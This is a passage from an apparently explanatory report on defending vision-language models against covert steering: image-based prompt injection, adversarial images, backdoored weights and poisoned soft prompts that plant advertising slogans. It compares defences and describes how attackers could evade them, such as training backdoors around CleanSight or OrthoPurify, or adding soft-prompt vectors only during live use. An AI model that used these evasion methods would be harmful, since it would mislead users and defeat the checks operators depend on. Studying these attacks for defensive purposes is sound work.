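| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 97.8% |

Pictionary helped Claude Haiku 4.5 most and barely helped Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each showed an improvement of only one case. Pictionary is therefore most useful for a model that is fairly easy to attack through text but strongly favours text over images. Pictionary and Guo and colleagues' training have had the most thorough adaptive testing of the defences against written instructions.

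When there is no attack, the defence's effect on performance depends on the task. Success on customer-service tasks fell by only 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points. On 100 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, Kimi-K2.6 solved 65% with or without the defence, but GPT-5.4 mini fell from 66% to 56% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 66% to 57%. To edit a file, these models have to quote the old code exactly, and one misread character makes the edit fail. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to match the old code in 0.8% of its edits when it received text and in 37.4% when it received images. It could often retry a failed edit, so its success rate on whole tasks fell much less.

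Models also misread long account numbers, sometimes by adding or dropping a zero. Such an error could matter more than a failed edit, because a payment to the wrong account may go through. Sending images instead of text raised the price of each task by 26% to 55%.

The researchers say that Pictionary gives no protection against image attacks. An attacker's words in a photo, a screenshot or a scanned document are already in the form that the defence would have given them. The same is true of a trained image. Pictionary might weaken an attack that uses both text and an image, such as Chen and colleagues' attack on OpenClaw, but nobody has tested this.

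All the attacks in these tests were meant to make the model use a tool. Getting a model to mention something favourably requires a much smaller change in its behaviour, so web pages designed for covert steering could succeed more often.

### Cleaning the picture

A trained image depends on precise changes to many pixels, so a defender can try to disturb them before the model processes the picture. JPEG compression does this by discarding fine detail that people barely notice. A defender can also add random noise to try to drown out the attacker's changes. Diffusion-based cleaning adds noise and then removes it with an image generator trained to restore noisy pictures, which should produce a similar picture without the attacker's changes.

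Zhang and colleagues tried all three defences against their own attack on MiniGPT-4, using DiffPure as the diffusion-based method. They also tested a stronger attack that uses Bailey and colleagues' technique of putting a visible trained patch on the picture. The table shows the share of answers with the tone the attacker wanted.

| Picture | Cleaning | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photo | None | 18% | 16% |
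| Trained image | None | 44% | 33% |
| Trained image | JPEG | 23% | 10% |
| Trained image | Random noise | 66% | 32% |
| Trained image | DiffPure | 23% | 11% |
| Visible patch | None | 54% | 33% |
| Visible patch | JPEG | 52% | 26% |
| Visible patch | Random noise | 55% | 32% |
| Visible patch | DiffPure | 25% | 18% |

JPEG compression cut positive answers from 44% to 23%, close to the 18% for the original photos. Zhang and colleagues write that the results for noise were similar, but their figures show that noise failed as a defence here, since the share of positive answers rose to 66% and negative answers hardly changed.

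The visible patch got past JPEG compression, which takes little compute and had worked well against the original attack. Against DiffPure, the patch's success rates were only slightly above those for unaltered photos, yet Zhang and colleagues conclude that it improves success against every defence they tested. The patch is also easy to see, and they did not design an adaptive attack that people wouldn't notice, which they leave to future research. An attacker could try to include the cleaning step in training so that the image still works after cleaning. Until someone tests this on a current model, JPEG compression can be considered effective only against attackers who don't expect it.

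These tests did not measure how much cleaning harms answers about normal photos. Lu and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of the harm from noise, though it used very heavy noise. Correct answers about clean pictures fell from 49.6% to 46.8% on Qwen2-VL, but from 65.5% to 42.8% on the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3.5. DiffPure works best on pictures like those its image generator was trained on, and Zhang and colleagues warn that other kinds may require a new generator. If a charity used it to clean photos of handwritten forms, for example, the cleaned forms might contain different letters.

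Compression that leaves the text on a receipt readable will also leave an attacker's plain lettering readable. An operator who wants protection from both altered images and injected instructions therefore needs a separate defence against the instructions.

### Comparing a picture with altered copies of itself

A defender can test a picture for tampering instead of cleaning it. The test compares the image encoder's output before and after a harmless edit, such as a slight blur or a change of colour. The output should stay much the same for an ordinary photo, because the edit leaves its content intact. If the picture has been altered, the edit may destroy the attacker's changes, in which case the output will shift more.

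Zhang and colleagues made six kinds of edited copies and used cosine similarity to compare the encoder's output for each copy with its output for the original picture. The table gives the average similarities.

| Model | Original photos | Trained images |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.860 | 0.605 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.496 | 0.310 |
| LLaVA | 0.452 | 0.396 |

On MiniGPT-4, the gap is wide enough to be useful. On LLaVA, it is only 0.056, while the scores within each group typically varied by about 0.16. If the scores in both groups followed a bell curve, the best cut-off would classify about 57% of pictures correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing.

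The additional effect of an attack is hard to detect on LLaVA because its encoder's output changed a great deal even when normal photos were edited harmlessly. The encoder's outputs for an original photo and its flipped copy had a similarity of 0.990 on MiniGPT-4 but only 0.322 on LLaVA. The trained images were even more similar to their colour-altered copies (0.407) than the original photos were to theirs (0.337).

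The check needs only a few extra runs of the encoder, which is much smaller than the language model. But Zhang and colleagues report averages instead of false-alarm rates, so an operator can't tell how many unaltered photos the check would reject. They also tested it on images that weren't designed to evade it. An attacker with the encoder's weights could add a term to the loss that rewards similarity between the image and its edited copies.

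### Image encoders that resist small changes

The defences so far leave the encoder as it is. Adversarial fine-tuning changes the encoder itself, by training it on altered pictures so that small changes affect its output less. *Robust CLIP* (2024) applied this to CLIP, whose image encoder LLaVA uses. In simplified form, the training solves two problems at once:

minimise over θ the average of: max over δ of ‖ F_θ(x + δ) − F₀(x) ‖², with no value in δ larger than ε

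F₀ is the original encoder, which stays frozen, and F_θ is the copy being trained. For each picture x, the software first searches for the change δ that moves the copy's output furthest from the original's, then adjusts the copy's weights to reduce that distance. Because the copy's output stays close to the output LLaVA's language model was trained on, a developer can put the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining the rest.

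In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add captions to this training, pulling the output for an altered picture towards the picture's own caption and away from the most similar wrong one. In one example, LLaVA with its original encoder described an altered photo of a crane as a man on a lawn mower. With either of two earlier robust encoders it described a giraffe, and with the new encoder it recognised the crane.

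That comparison favours the defence more than it appears to. The researchers made the adversarial pictures by attacking the original LLaVA and then swapped in the new encoders, so the attack wasn't designed for the encoder it faced. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (October 2026) tests robust encoders in LLaVA more strictly, by generating a new attack against each version of the model and keeping the worst result for each picture. Future claims about robust encoders should have to pass a test like this.

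Making a model more resistant to attack usually lowers its accuracy on normal pictures. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that standard adversarial fine-tuning causes a severe loss of this kind, and proposes a method that reduces it, including on LLaVA. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports that one robust version of CLIP correctly classified an average of 56.1% of normal pictures across 14 image sets, but only 35.1% when an attack could change each colour value by up to 1/255, the smallest possible change.

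Attackers can change images far more than the tests of robust encoders allowed. The LLaVA tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues and in the October paper allowed changes of up to 2/255, while Schlarmann and Hein's delayed recommendations used 8/255 and Zhang and colleagues usually allowed 32/255. The tests also looked for wrong captions and answers, so they could miss a steered answer that is right about everything in the picture. Robust encoders may well make trained images harder to produce, but the published evidence does not show that they would stop covert steering by image changes as large as attackers use.

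Zhang and colleagues observe that little of the research on robust training has reached production models, and they suggest that the loss of accuracy is one reason.

### When the operator is the attacker

All these defences assume that the operator wants to protect users. An operator who writes a hidden sales pitch into the system prompt has no reason to install them, and installing them would not remove the pitch. Pictionary leaves the system prompt as text, with its full authority. ARGUS and the image checks in MPIDetector look for instructions in pictures, but the user's photo is genuine and contains nothing to remove.

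Instruction ranking can worsen covert steering by the operator, because it teaches the model to follow the operator when the user wants something else. A user who asks for neutral advice may then be less likely to get it. After Guo and colleagues' training, GPT-5 mini's score on a test of following system prompts also rose from 0.92 to 0.96, which is desirable if the prompt is honest.

A model provider could use the ranking against a dishonest operator by forbidding undisclosed advertising in its own message, which outranks the developer's in OpenAI's scheme. This would require a model that reliably puts the provider first, but the training did not improve the score for conflicts between the provider and the developer, which stayed at 0.86. The score for conflicts between the developer and the user rose from 0.83 to 0.95. An operator who runs an open model on its own machines could also leave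 out the provider's message.

Disclosing prompts would let outsiders see what an operator has told the model. The mismatch between Grok's published and actual prompts showed that voluntary disclosure isn't enough. A provider that hosts the model receives the real prompt with every request, so it could compute a short code from the prompt's text and attach it to each answer. The code would change if anyone edited the prompt, so anyone could check whether the published prompt produces the same code. This would not reveal changes the operator makes to an answer after the model writes it.

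Operators could also be required to label sponsored advice, but Salvi and colleagues' experiment suggests that labels help people recognise promotion more than they change what people choose.

Outside testers can look for steering without seeing the operator's prompt, by sending the same photos and questions to the application and to the underlying model without that prompt, then comparing how often each brand appears. Suppose the plain model mentions a certain restaurant chain in 10% of its answers about food and the application does so in 30%. About 62 questions to each would give testers an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Testers wouldn't know which subject the operator had chosen, but checking 50 subjects would take only 6,200 queries, or $62 at one cent each. At the usual 5% threshold, two or three subjects would look suspicious by chance, so the testers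 would have to repeat those with new questions.

Such a test requires knowing which model the application uses. An operator who recognised the testers' accounts could give them unsteered answers, so testers would do better to use ordinary accounts and the kinds of photos that customers upload. A difference between the two sets of answers doesn't prove deception, since a supermarket's cooking app, for example, may openly favour the supermarket's own products. Testers would therefore have to compare the slant they measure with what the operator has told its users.

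## Defences against poisoned soft prompts and model weights

Cleaning photos and checking prompts won't protect users if the attacker has planted the behaviour in the model itself. A developer can remove poisoned examples before training, inspect or repair a finished model before deploying it, and look for signs of an attack while people use it. Researchers have proposed defences for each stage, but they have tested most of them on artificial triggers such as patches, and few tests cover a model that advertises when someone asks an ordinary question such as where to eat.

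### Filtering the training data

*Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (2025) introduces a filter called *Believe Your Eyes*. It fine-tunes a VLM on the suspect data, then measures how widely the model spreads its attention over each picture. A trigger tends to pull attention towards a small, meaningless area, so the filter sorts the examples into two groups and discards the one with more concentrated attention. The developer then retrains on the rest. In the paper's tests, this cut attack success to nearly zero without harming normal performance.

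This filter did much worse against attacks that need one trigger in the image and another in the question. In *Beyond Static Cues* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), such attacks still succeeded 81.3% of the time on average after this filter, 71.8% after another filter based on attention, and 5.2% after the paper's own method, EVO-Detect.

EVO-Detect also needs a model fine-tuned on the suspect data. It gives the model each example in full, then without the image, then without the text, and compares the probabilities of the next token at each of the first five positions in the answer. With D as the distance between two sets of probabilities, it calculates:

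gap = D( full input, image only ) − D( full input, text only )

A large positive gap means the answer depends mainly on the text, and a large negative gap means it depends mainly on the image. Poisoned examples tend to have unusual gaps at several positions in a row. The method combines these gaps with attention measurements and compares the results with those for a small set of trusted examples.

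Checking the first five tokens is a good way to catch an attack that replaces the whole answer. In the advertising attack by Yao and colleagues, however, those tokens begin a normal, helpful reply, and the slogan comes at the end. EVO-Detect would probably miss the slogan unless the developer extended the check to the whole answer.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, avoid training a model on the suspect data at all. They reason that a few poisoned examples can only change a model if they all push it in the same direction, and that this leaves patterns across the dataset. TraceGuard looks for them with ready-made image and text encoders. One of its six measures, in words, is:

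support for example i = average similarity between its text and the texts of the k images most like its own

Low support means the text is unusual for that kind of picture. Other measures count how often a phrase recurs and test whether deleting it makes the text more like its neighbours. TraceGuard ranks the examples in several ways and removes those near the top of several rankings. It also chooses how many to remove, since the developer doesn't know how many are poisoned.

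Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. At those rates, a dataset of 100,000 examples, 1,000 of them poisoned, would lose about 5,300 clean examples and keep 16 poisoned ones. If the attacker had supplied 10,000 examples, 160 would remain. That might be enough for the attack to work, since Yao and colleagues reached an F1 score of 0.92 with 100 triggered examples, although their dataset was far smaller. In 6 of the 19 set-ups, the measure of attack success stayed above 1% after filtering. Attackers who knew the method could sometimes evade it. It also removed examples from datasets that contained no poison.

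A fixed slogan should be easy to find even without these tools. In Yao and colleagues' food dataset, 23.6% of the answers end with the same sentence, so a program that counts repeated sentences would rank it first. The same program would miss a political slant that is worded differently each time. Filtering training data doesn't help a developer who downloads finished weights and never sees that data.

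### Training methods that resist poison

Some defences leave the poisoned examples in place and try to stop the model from learning to connect the trigger with the message. RoCLIP, a method for image-text encoders such as CLIP, pairs altered images with captions of similar meaning that belong to other pictures. This makes it harder for the encoder to link a particular image pattern to a particular text. RoCLIP would not have stopped the attack by Yao and colleagues, who left the image encoder frozen and trained the language model. They also point out that a training defence designed for instruction-tuned VLMs assumes an artificial trigger.

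*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes a defence for text-only models in which the developer deliberately poisons 1% of the training data. This merges the attacker's backdoor with one the developer controls, so that breaking one also breaks the other. Attack success fell to nearly zero for several kinds of trigger, but smaller shares of defensive poison failed against the stronger triggers. One of the planted behaviours was to insult the user while still giving the right answer, which resembles adding an advertisement to good advice because both attach something unwanted to a correct reply. The method has not been tested on a VLM or against a trigger as broad as a request for advice about food.

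### Checking where a model came from

Before looking for a backdoor in a downloaded model, a developer can check whether the files are the ones the publisher released. One way is to compare checksums, short codes that change if anyone edits the file. A digital signature also ties the file to the holder of a secret key, so an intruder who replaced the model on a download site could not produce a valid signature.

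These checks show who released a model and whether anyone has changed it since, but not what the publisher trained it to do. An attacker who releases a poisoned cooking assistant under their own name can still sign it.

A record of origin would help more if it listed the original model, the training data, the code and the people responsible for each step. Outsiders could then repeat the training or at least examine the data. But the record is only as reliable as its author, unless someone independent has observed or repeated the training.

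Comparing weights can confirm part of such a record. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that anyone can compare a model with the official release to see which parts have changed. If a supplier claims to have trained only the projection layer, a change in the language model would show that the claim is false. Yao and colleagues' poisoned model would pass this check, because honest fine-tuning also changes the language model. Comparing a model's code with an official version, if one exists, would reveal the lines that Briglia and colleagues' reviewers overlooked.

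### Searching for the trigger

A defender who suspects a particular behaviour can search for an input that causes it. The search tries many candidates and keeps those that produce the behaviour across a range of prompts. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible tokens at about 30,000, so a three-token text trigger has about 27 trillion possible forms.

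They reduce the work by starting with promising single tokens and adding more one at a time. Their search also has to ignore words that cause the behaviour without a backdoor, such as "terrible", which pushes a film-review classifier towards "negative". The method therefore lowers a candidate's score if the candidate affects the model's activations in much the same way as ordinary examples of the target category. It recovered the real trigger phrases.

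*CSO-LLM* (2026) also recovered real triggers, using a similar penalty. Its method assumes that the model chooses from a fixed list of one-token answers. The paper describes searching for triggers as hardest in models that write freely, and VLMs that give advice are in this group.

*ToxScreen* (2026) searches for behaviours closer to covert steering, including a negative tone and hostility towards a named person or organisation. One of its tests inserts each of about 24,000 tokens into about 150 prompts, giving 3.6 million combinations for a one-token trigger. The defender has to name the suspected behaviour in advance, and harmless tokens can also score highly.

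Such a search may work better against Yao and colleagues' backdoor than they suggest. They argue that it has no single pattern to find, since any food and any wording of the request may set it off. But their model added the slogan to 87% of its answers when food appeared only in the text of a request, so a search for text that produces the slogan might well find "recommend" and "pizza". The larger obstacle is that the defender doesn't know the slogan. The defender could search for text that produces any web address or brand name, but a model without the backdoor also names brands when people ask for recommendations, so the defender would need to compare the results with those from the original model.

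Ordinary words can also serve as triggers in text classifiers. *SCOUT* (2025) planted backdoors that respond to normal medical vocabulary, and detected them by measuring how strongly each word pushed the model towards a category. It leaves text-generating models for future research.

### Repairing the weights

If a model may have a backdoor, the developer can train it further on clean examples in the hope of removing the backdoor. Yang, Zhou and colleagues compared this with OrthoPurify, a more selective method, in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (October 2026).

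OrthoPurify relies on the original weights being public. It subtracts them from the suspect weights to get the fine-tuning update, ΔW, then uses singular value decomposition to split the update into directions ordered by size. When the researchers compared poisoned and clean updates, most of the main directions lay within 30° of each other, but one direction in the poisoned update was more than 70° from any in the clean one. Removing that direction cut attack success to nearly zero.

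A defender doesn't have a clean version of the suspect model for comparison, so OrthoPurify makes a rough one. It trains the original weights for eight steps using 64 clean examples, which is enough to reveal the directions that honest training would take. It then collects the suspect directions that differ by more than 50° in a matrix D and subtracts them:

W_repaired = W_suspect − ΔW · D · Dᵀ

The researchers tested LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL with six attacks on two tasks. All the triggers were in the image, and the message was always "you have been hacked lol". The table shows attack success for LLaVA on questions about images, with its score on clean questions in brackets.

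| Attack | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | OrthoPurify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92% (76.9) | 99% (67.1) | 0% (77.5) |
| Picture blended over the image | 99% (67.8) | 98% (69.3) | 0% (65.5) |
| Slight warping | 96% (76.1) | 88% (69.1) | 0% (79.7) |
| Code hidden in the pixels | 99% (66.4) | 94% (64.5) | 0% (66.8) |
| Patch, message inserted in the answer (TrojVLM) | 100% (75.4) | 99% (65.4) | 0% (76.7) |
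| Patch, message inserted in the answer (VLOOD) | 99% (70.2) | 96% (69.1) | 0% (61.4) |

OrthoPurify stopped every attack in the main tests, usually with little loss of accuracy, though accuracy fell by almost nine points in the last row. Clean fine-tuning barely affected the backdoors in LLaVA. On Qwen3-VL, it removed or nearly removed five of the six backdoors on this task but badly damaged the model, whose score on clean questions fell from 83.6 to 8.7 in the worst case. Two methods that prune parts of the network left the attack success rate above 93% in every test on Qwen3-VL.

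OrthoPurify's main experiments put the backdoor in the component that connects the image encoder to the language model, but the method also removed two backdoors planted by training all 7 billion parameters of LLaVA. It largely preserved the accuracy of models without a backdoor, so a developer could use it as a precaution.

The researchers also simulated an attacker who trained the backdoor to stay close to the normal directions. OrthoPurify still stopped the attack with the threshold lowered from 50° to 20°. A defender wouldn't know which threshold an attack required, and Yang, Zhou and colleagues suggest using the lowest one that preserves accuracy.

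Of the defences tested on patches, OrthoPurify perhaps has the best chance against a trigger based on ordinary meaning, because it never examines the trigger. It looks for changes that clean training would not have made, and training a model to add a slogan to food advice could produce such a change. A general political slant might be harder to separate from the rest of the update. OrthoPurify could also wrongly treat a legitimate skill as a backdoor if the skill is unusual and the 64 clean examples don't cover it. Testing the method on Yao and colleagues' model would be a simple next experiment.

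### Correcting attention while the model runs

CleanSight, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues published in March 2026, defends a model while it is in use, without changing its weights. The researchers found that a trigger in an image draws the model's attention away from the user's question, an effect they call attention stealing. In LLaVA-1.5, this is easiest to detect in the middle layers, where the model combines the image with the text.

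A layer has several attention heads, each with its own way of distributing attention. For every head in three middle layers, CleanSight calculates:

s = attention on the image ÷ attention on the question

It compares these ratios with their averages μ and standard deviations σ on 200 clean examples:

d = ‖ ( s − μ ) ÷ σ ‖

If d is higher than it is for 99% of the clean examples, CleanSight treats the input as poisoned. It finds the visual tokens that receive unusually high attention and stops the later layers from using them. The model can still use the rest of the picture to answer the question.

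The next table gives results for LLaVA-1.5 on the same kind of task. Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained their own poisoned models, so the starting scores differ from those above.

| Attack | Success before | Success after | Clean score before | Clean score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 0% | 62.9 | 62.6 |
| Blended picture | 100% | 0% | 67.1 | 68.4 |
| Slight warping | 100% | 0% | 68.1 | 68.1 |
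| Hidden code | 99% | 0% | 65.5 | 63.0 |
| TrojVLM | 100% | 3% | 68.4 | 65.5 |
| VLOOD | 100% | 0% | 53.7 | 65.0 |

Blurring the images left the success rate of all six attacks at 98% or more. CleanSight also cut the success rate to zero for three attacks on Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, and it lowered the clean score by at most 2.6 points.

The researchers then trained backdoors to avoid CleanSight, for instance by keeping the attention ratios normal or spreading attention evenly over the image. At most 7.4% of these attacks succeeded. This is better evidence that CleanSight works than the results for attackers who didn't know about it, although Yang, Zhou and colleagues found in their own test that TrojVLM succeeded against CleanSight 11.7% of the time.

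CleanSight doesn't suit the advertising attack. When a user photographs sushi and asks for a restaurant, the model should attend to the sushi, so removing those visual tokens would also remove what the user was asking about. When the user mentions food only in words, the picture contains no trigger to remove. More clean reference examples would not solve the problem, because malicious and useful attention fall on the same part of the input.

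### Defences tested against the advertising backdoor

Yao and colleagues tried two general defences on their InternVL3 model, which they had fine-tuned to advertise a food website. The first, an instruction placed before the user's question, banned promotional content, links and domain names. It only lowered the F1 score for the advertising from 0.97 to 0.96.

They conclude that written instructions can't override a backdoor in the weights. A text-only experiment in *BadReasoner* (2025) is consistent with this. Its backdoor made a model reason at excessive length, and a system prompt asking for concise solutions didn't stop it. But InternVL3 is a poor model for testing this claim. It had scored only 0.25 when a system prompt told it to advertise, so it might have ignored a ban on advertising even without a backdoor. Qwen3-VL followed the advertising rule much better, so testing it would have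 been more informative.

The second defence was further training on clean data, with up to three passes over 100 to 1,000 examples:

| Clean examples | F1 after the first pass | Later F1 | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | Not applicable | 82% |
| 100 | Above 0.94 | Above 0.94 | 73% |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.83 to 0.85 | Not given in the text |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | Not given in the text | 56% |

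With 500 examples, the slogan became much less reliable and then largely came back, although the examples contained no new advertisements. Yao and colleagues suggest that the first pass disturbed the weights in general, including those that carry the backdoor. On this account, the slogan returned as the model recovered because the clean examples never contradicted it.

On a question about bicycle repair, a poisoned model should give the same answer as an unpoisoned one. The backdoor causes almost no error on such examples, so training on them does little to remove it. Clean training will have even less effect if the attacker has confined the slogan more closely to its trigger.

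The temporary drop is harder to explain, because one pass over 500 examples weakened the backdoor more than one pass over 1,000. If training weakened the backdoor through a general disturbance of the weights, the larger set should have weakened it at least as much. Repeating the training with different random orders would show whether the difference was due to chance.

The loss of accuracy may also be less serious than it looks. At 56%, InternVL3 was still more accurate on the food questions than before any fine-tuning, when it answered 46% correctly. When Yao and colleagues trained it on smaller versions of their poisoned dataset, it reached 52% with 800 examples and 63% with 1,600. Further training on 1,000 clean examples may have replaced much of what the model had learned from the original 3,200. A developer with that many clean examples might do as well by using them to train the official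 version, which would certainly not contain this backdoor.

Yao and colleagues propose training on counterexamples that pair requests that trigger the slogan with answers that omit it. These should work like the near misses in an attacker's data, because each one raises the loss when the model gives the slogan a high probability.

But a defender would need to know the trigger already to write those counterexamples. A more practical version would cover many subjects where advertisers might want influence, such as 20 ordinary requests for advice on each of 50 subjects. The official model could write the answers. Nobody has tested whether training on these examples would remove a backdoor or only teach the model to drop the slogan for the subjects and phrases they contain. To remove a biased tone, the defender would also have to decide what a neutral answer looks like.

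### Filtering the answers

Yao and colleagues did not test an output filter, though their attack seems easy to filter because every successful answer ends with exactly the same sentence. If an assistant gave 10,000 answers a day and 1% of them met the trigger, a model with 97% recall would repeat that sentence about 97 times a day. A program could count repeated endings and send the most common ones to a person, who would recognise approved disclaimers and notice an unknown website. An operator could also block links that aren't on an approved list.

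The filter by Tran and Nguyen, which removes words that make an answer less natural, almost eliminated two attacks that insert a fixed phrase. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) found in *TokenSwap* that a poisoned model produces such a phrase with unusual confidence because the phrase appeared so often in its training data. A detector that measured this confidence clearly separated triggered answers from normal ones in two earlier attacks.

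The same detector failed on the paper's own attack, which changes the relationships described in a picture's caption without adding a set phrase. One altered caption had kangaroos petting a woman. In one set of tests on five models, the attack succeeded in 73% to 85% of cases. It also survived clean fine-tuning better than a simpler backdoor trained on the same swapped captions.

An advertiser could evade a count of repeated sentences by training on many versions of the slogan, but the operator could still count how often the brand name recurs. A filter would have much more trouble detecting a model that describes one restaurant warmly and its rivals coolly, because each answer may be reasonable and the bias only becomes visible when someone compares many of them.

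### The shortage of defences for soft prompts

Very few defences seem to be designed specifically for poisoned soft prompts in VLMs. Yao and colleagues tested defences only on fine-tuned weights, not on the soft prompt. Li, Xiao and colleagues note that some research on CLIP uses prompt tuning to repair a compromised model, but there the defender supplies the soft prompt.

The defences for weights don't transfer easily to soft prompts. A checksum of the model will match the official one, because the attacker hasn't changed the weights. OrthoPurify compares two versions of the same weights, but a soft prompt may have no earlier version. CleanSight could run on a model with a soft prompt, but it would have the same difficulty with ordinary photos of food.

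Unlike poisoned weights, a soft prompt is stored separately from the model, so deleting it restores the original model exactly. An operator can therefore ask the same questions with and without the soft prompt and look for brands, links or opinions that appear only with it. If the soft prompt is advertised as improving recipes, the operator can also train a replacement on trusted examples. Yao and colleagues needed only 3,200 examples for theirs.

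Someone who controls the server could add the vectors during live use and leave them out during tests. The operator could catch this only by recording what reaches the model. A filter on the finished answers would still work, since it doesn't depend on how the slogan got into them.

### Tests that change one condition at a time

A paired test keeps everything the same except for one feature, to show what sets off a planted message. Yao and colleagues came close to this when they moved food between the picture and the text. A defender could use the same idea without knowing whether the model has a backdoor:

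| Picture | Question | What the test changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi | "Can you recommend somewhere to eat this?" | Starting point |
| Sushi | "What fish is this?" | Removes the request for advice |
| Bicycle | "Can you recommend somewhere to buy this?" | Changes the subject |
| Bicycle | "Can you recommend somewhere to eat sushi?" | Moves the subject from the picture to the text |
| Sushi | "Where should I go for dinner?" | Keeps the request but drops the word "recommend" |

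The defender gives each question to both the suspect model and the official model it came from. A slogan that appears only in the suspect model's answers to the first, fourth and fifth questions would suggest a rule about advice on food. If it appeared for the first and fourth but not the fifth, the trigger might be the word "recommend". These results would also settle whether Yao and colleagues' model responds to any request for advice or only to the words that usually express one.

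A tester who asks about the right subject needs only a few questions to find a fixed slogan. Yao and colleagues' weakest version, trained on 25 triggered examples, added the slogan to 61% of triggered answers. If answers are independent, five questions that meet the trigger condition would miss the slogan less than 1% of the time. Testing 200 subjects this way would take only 1,000 queries per model. The tester could still miss an obscure subject, or a rule with an additional condition, such as a particular language.

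Finding a change in tone takes many more answers. Suppose the official model describes a company positively in 50% of its answers and the suspect model does so in 60%. The tester would need about 385 independent answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Even then, the supplier might have an honest explanation, since fine-tuning a model on cheerful customer-service replies could make it more positive about everything. Asking the same questions about the company's competitors would help distinguish a generally cheerful model from one that favours a particular company.
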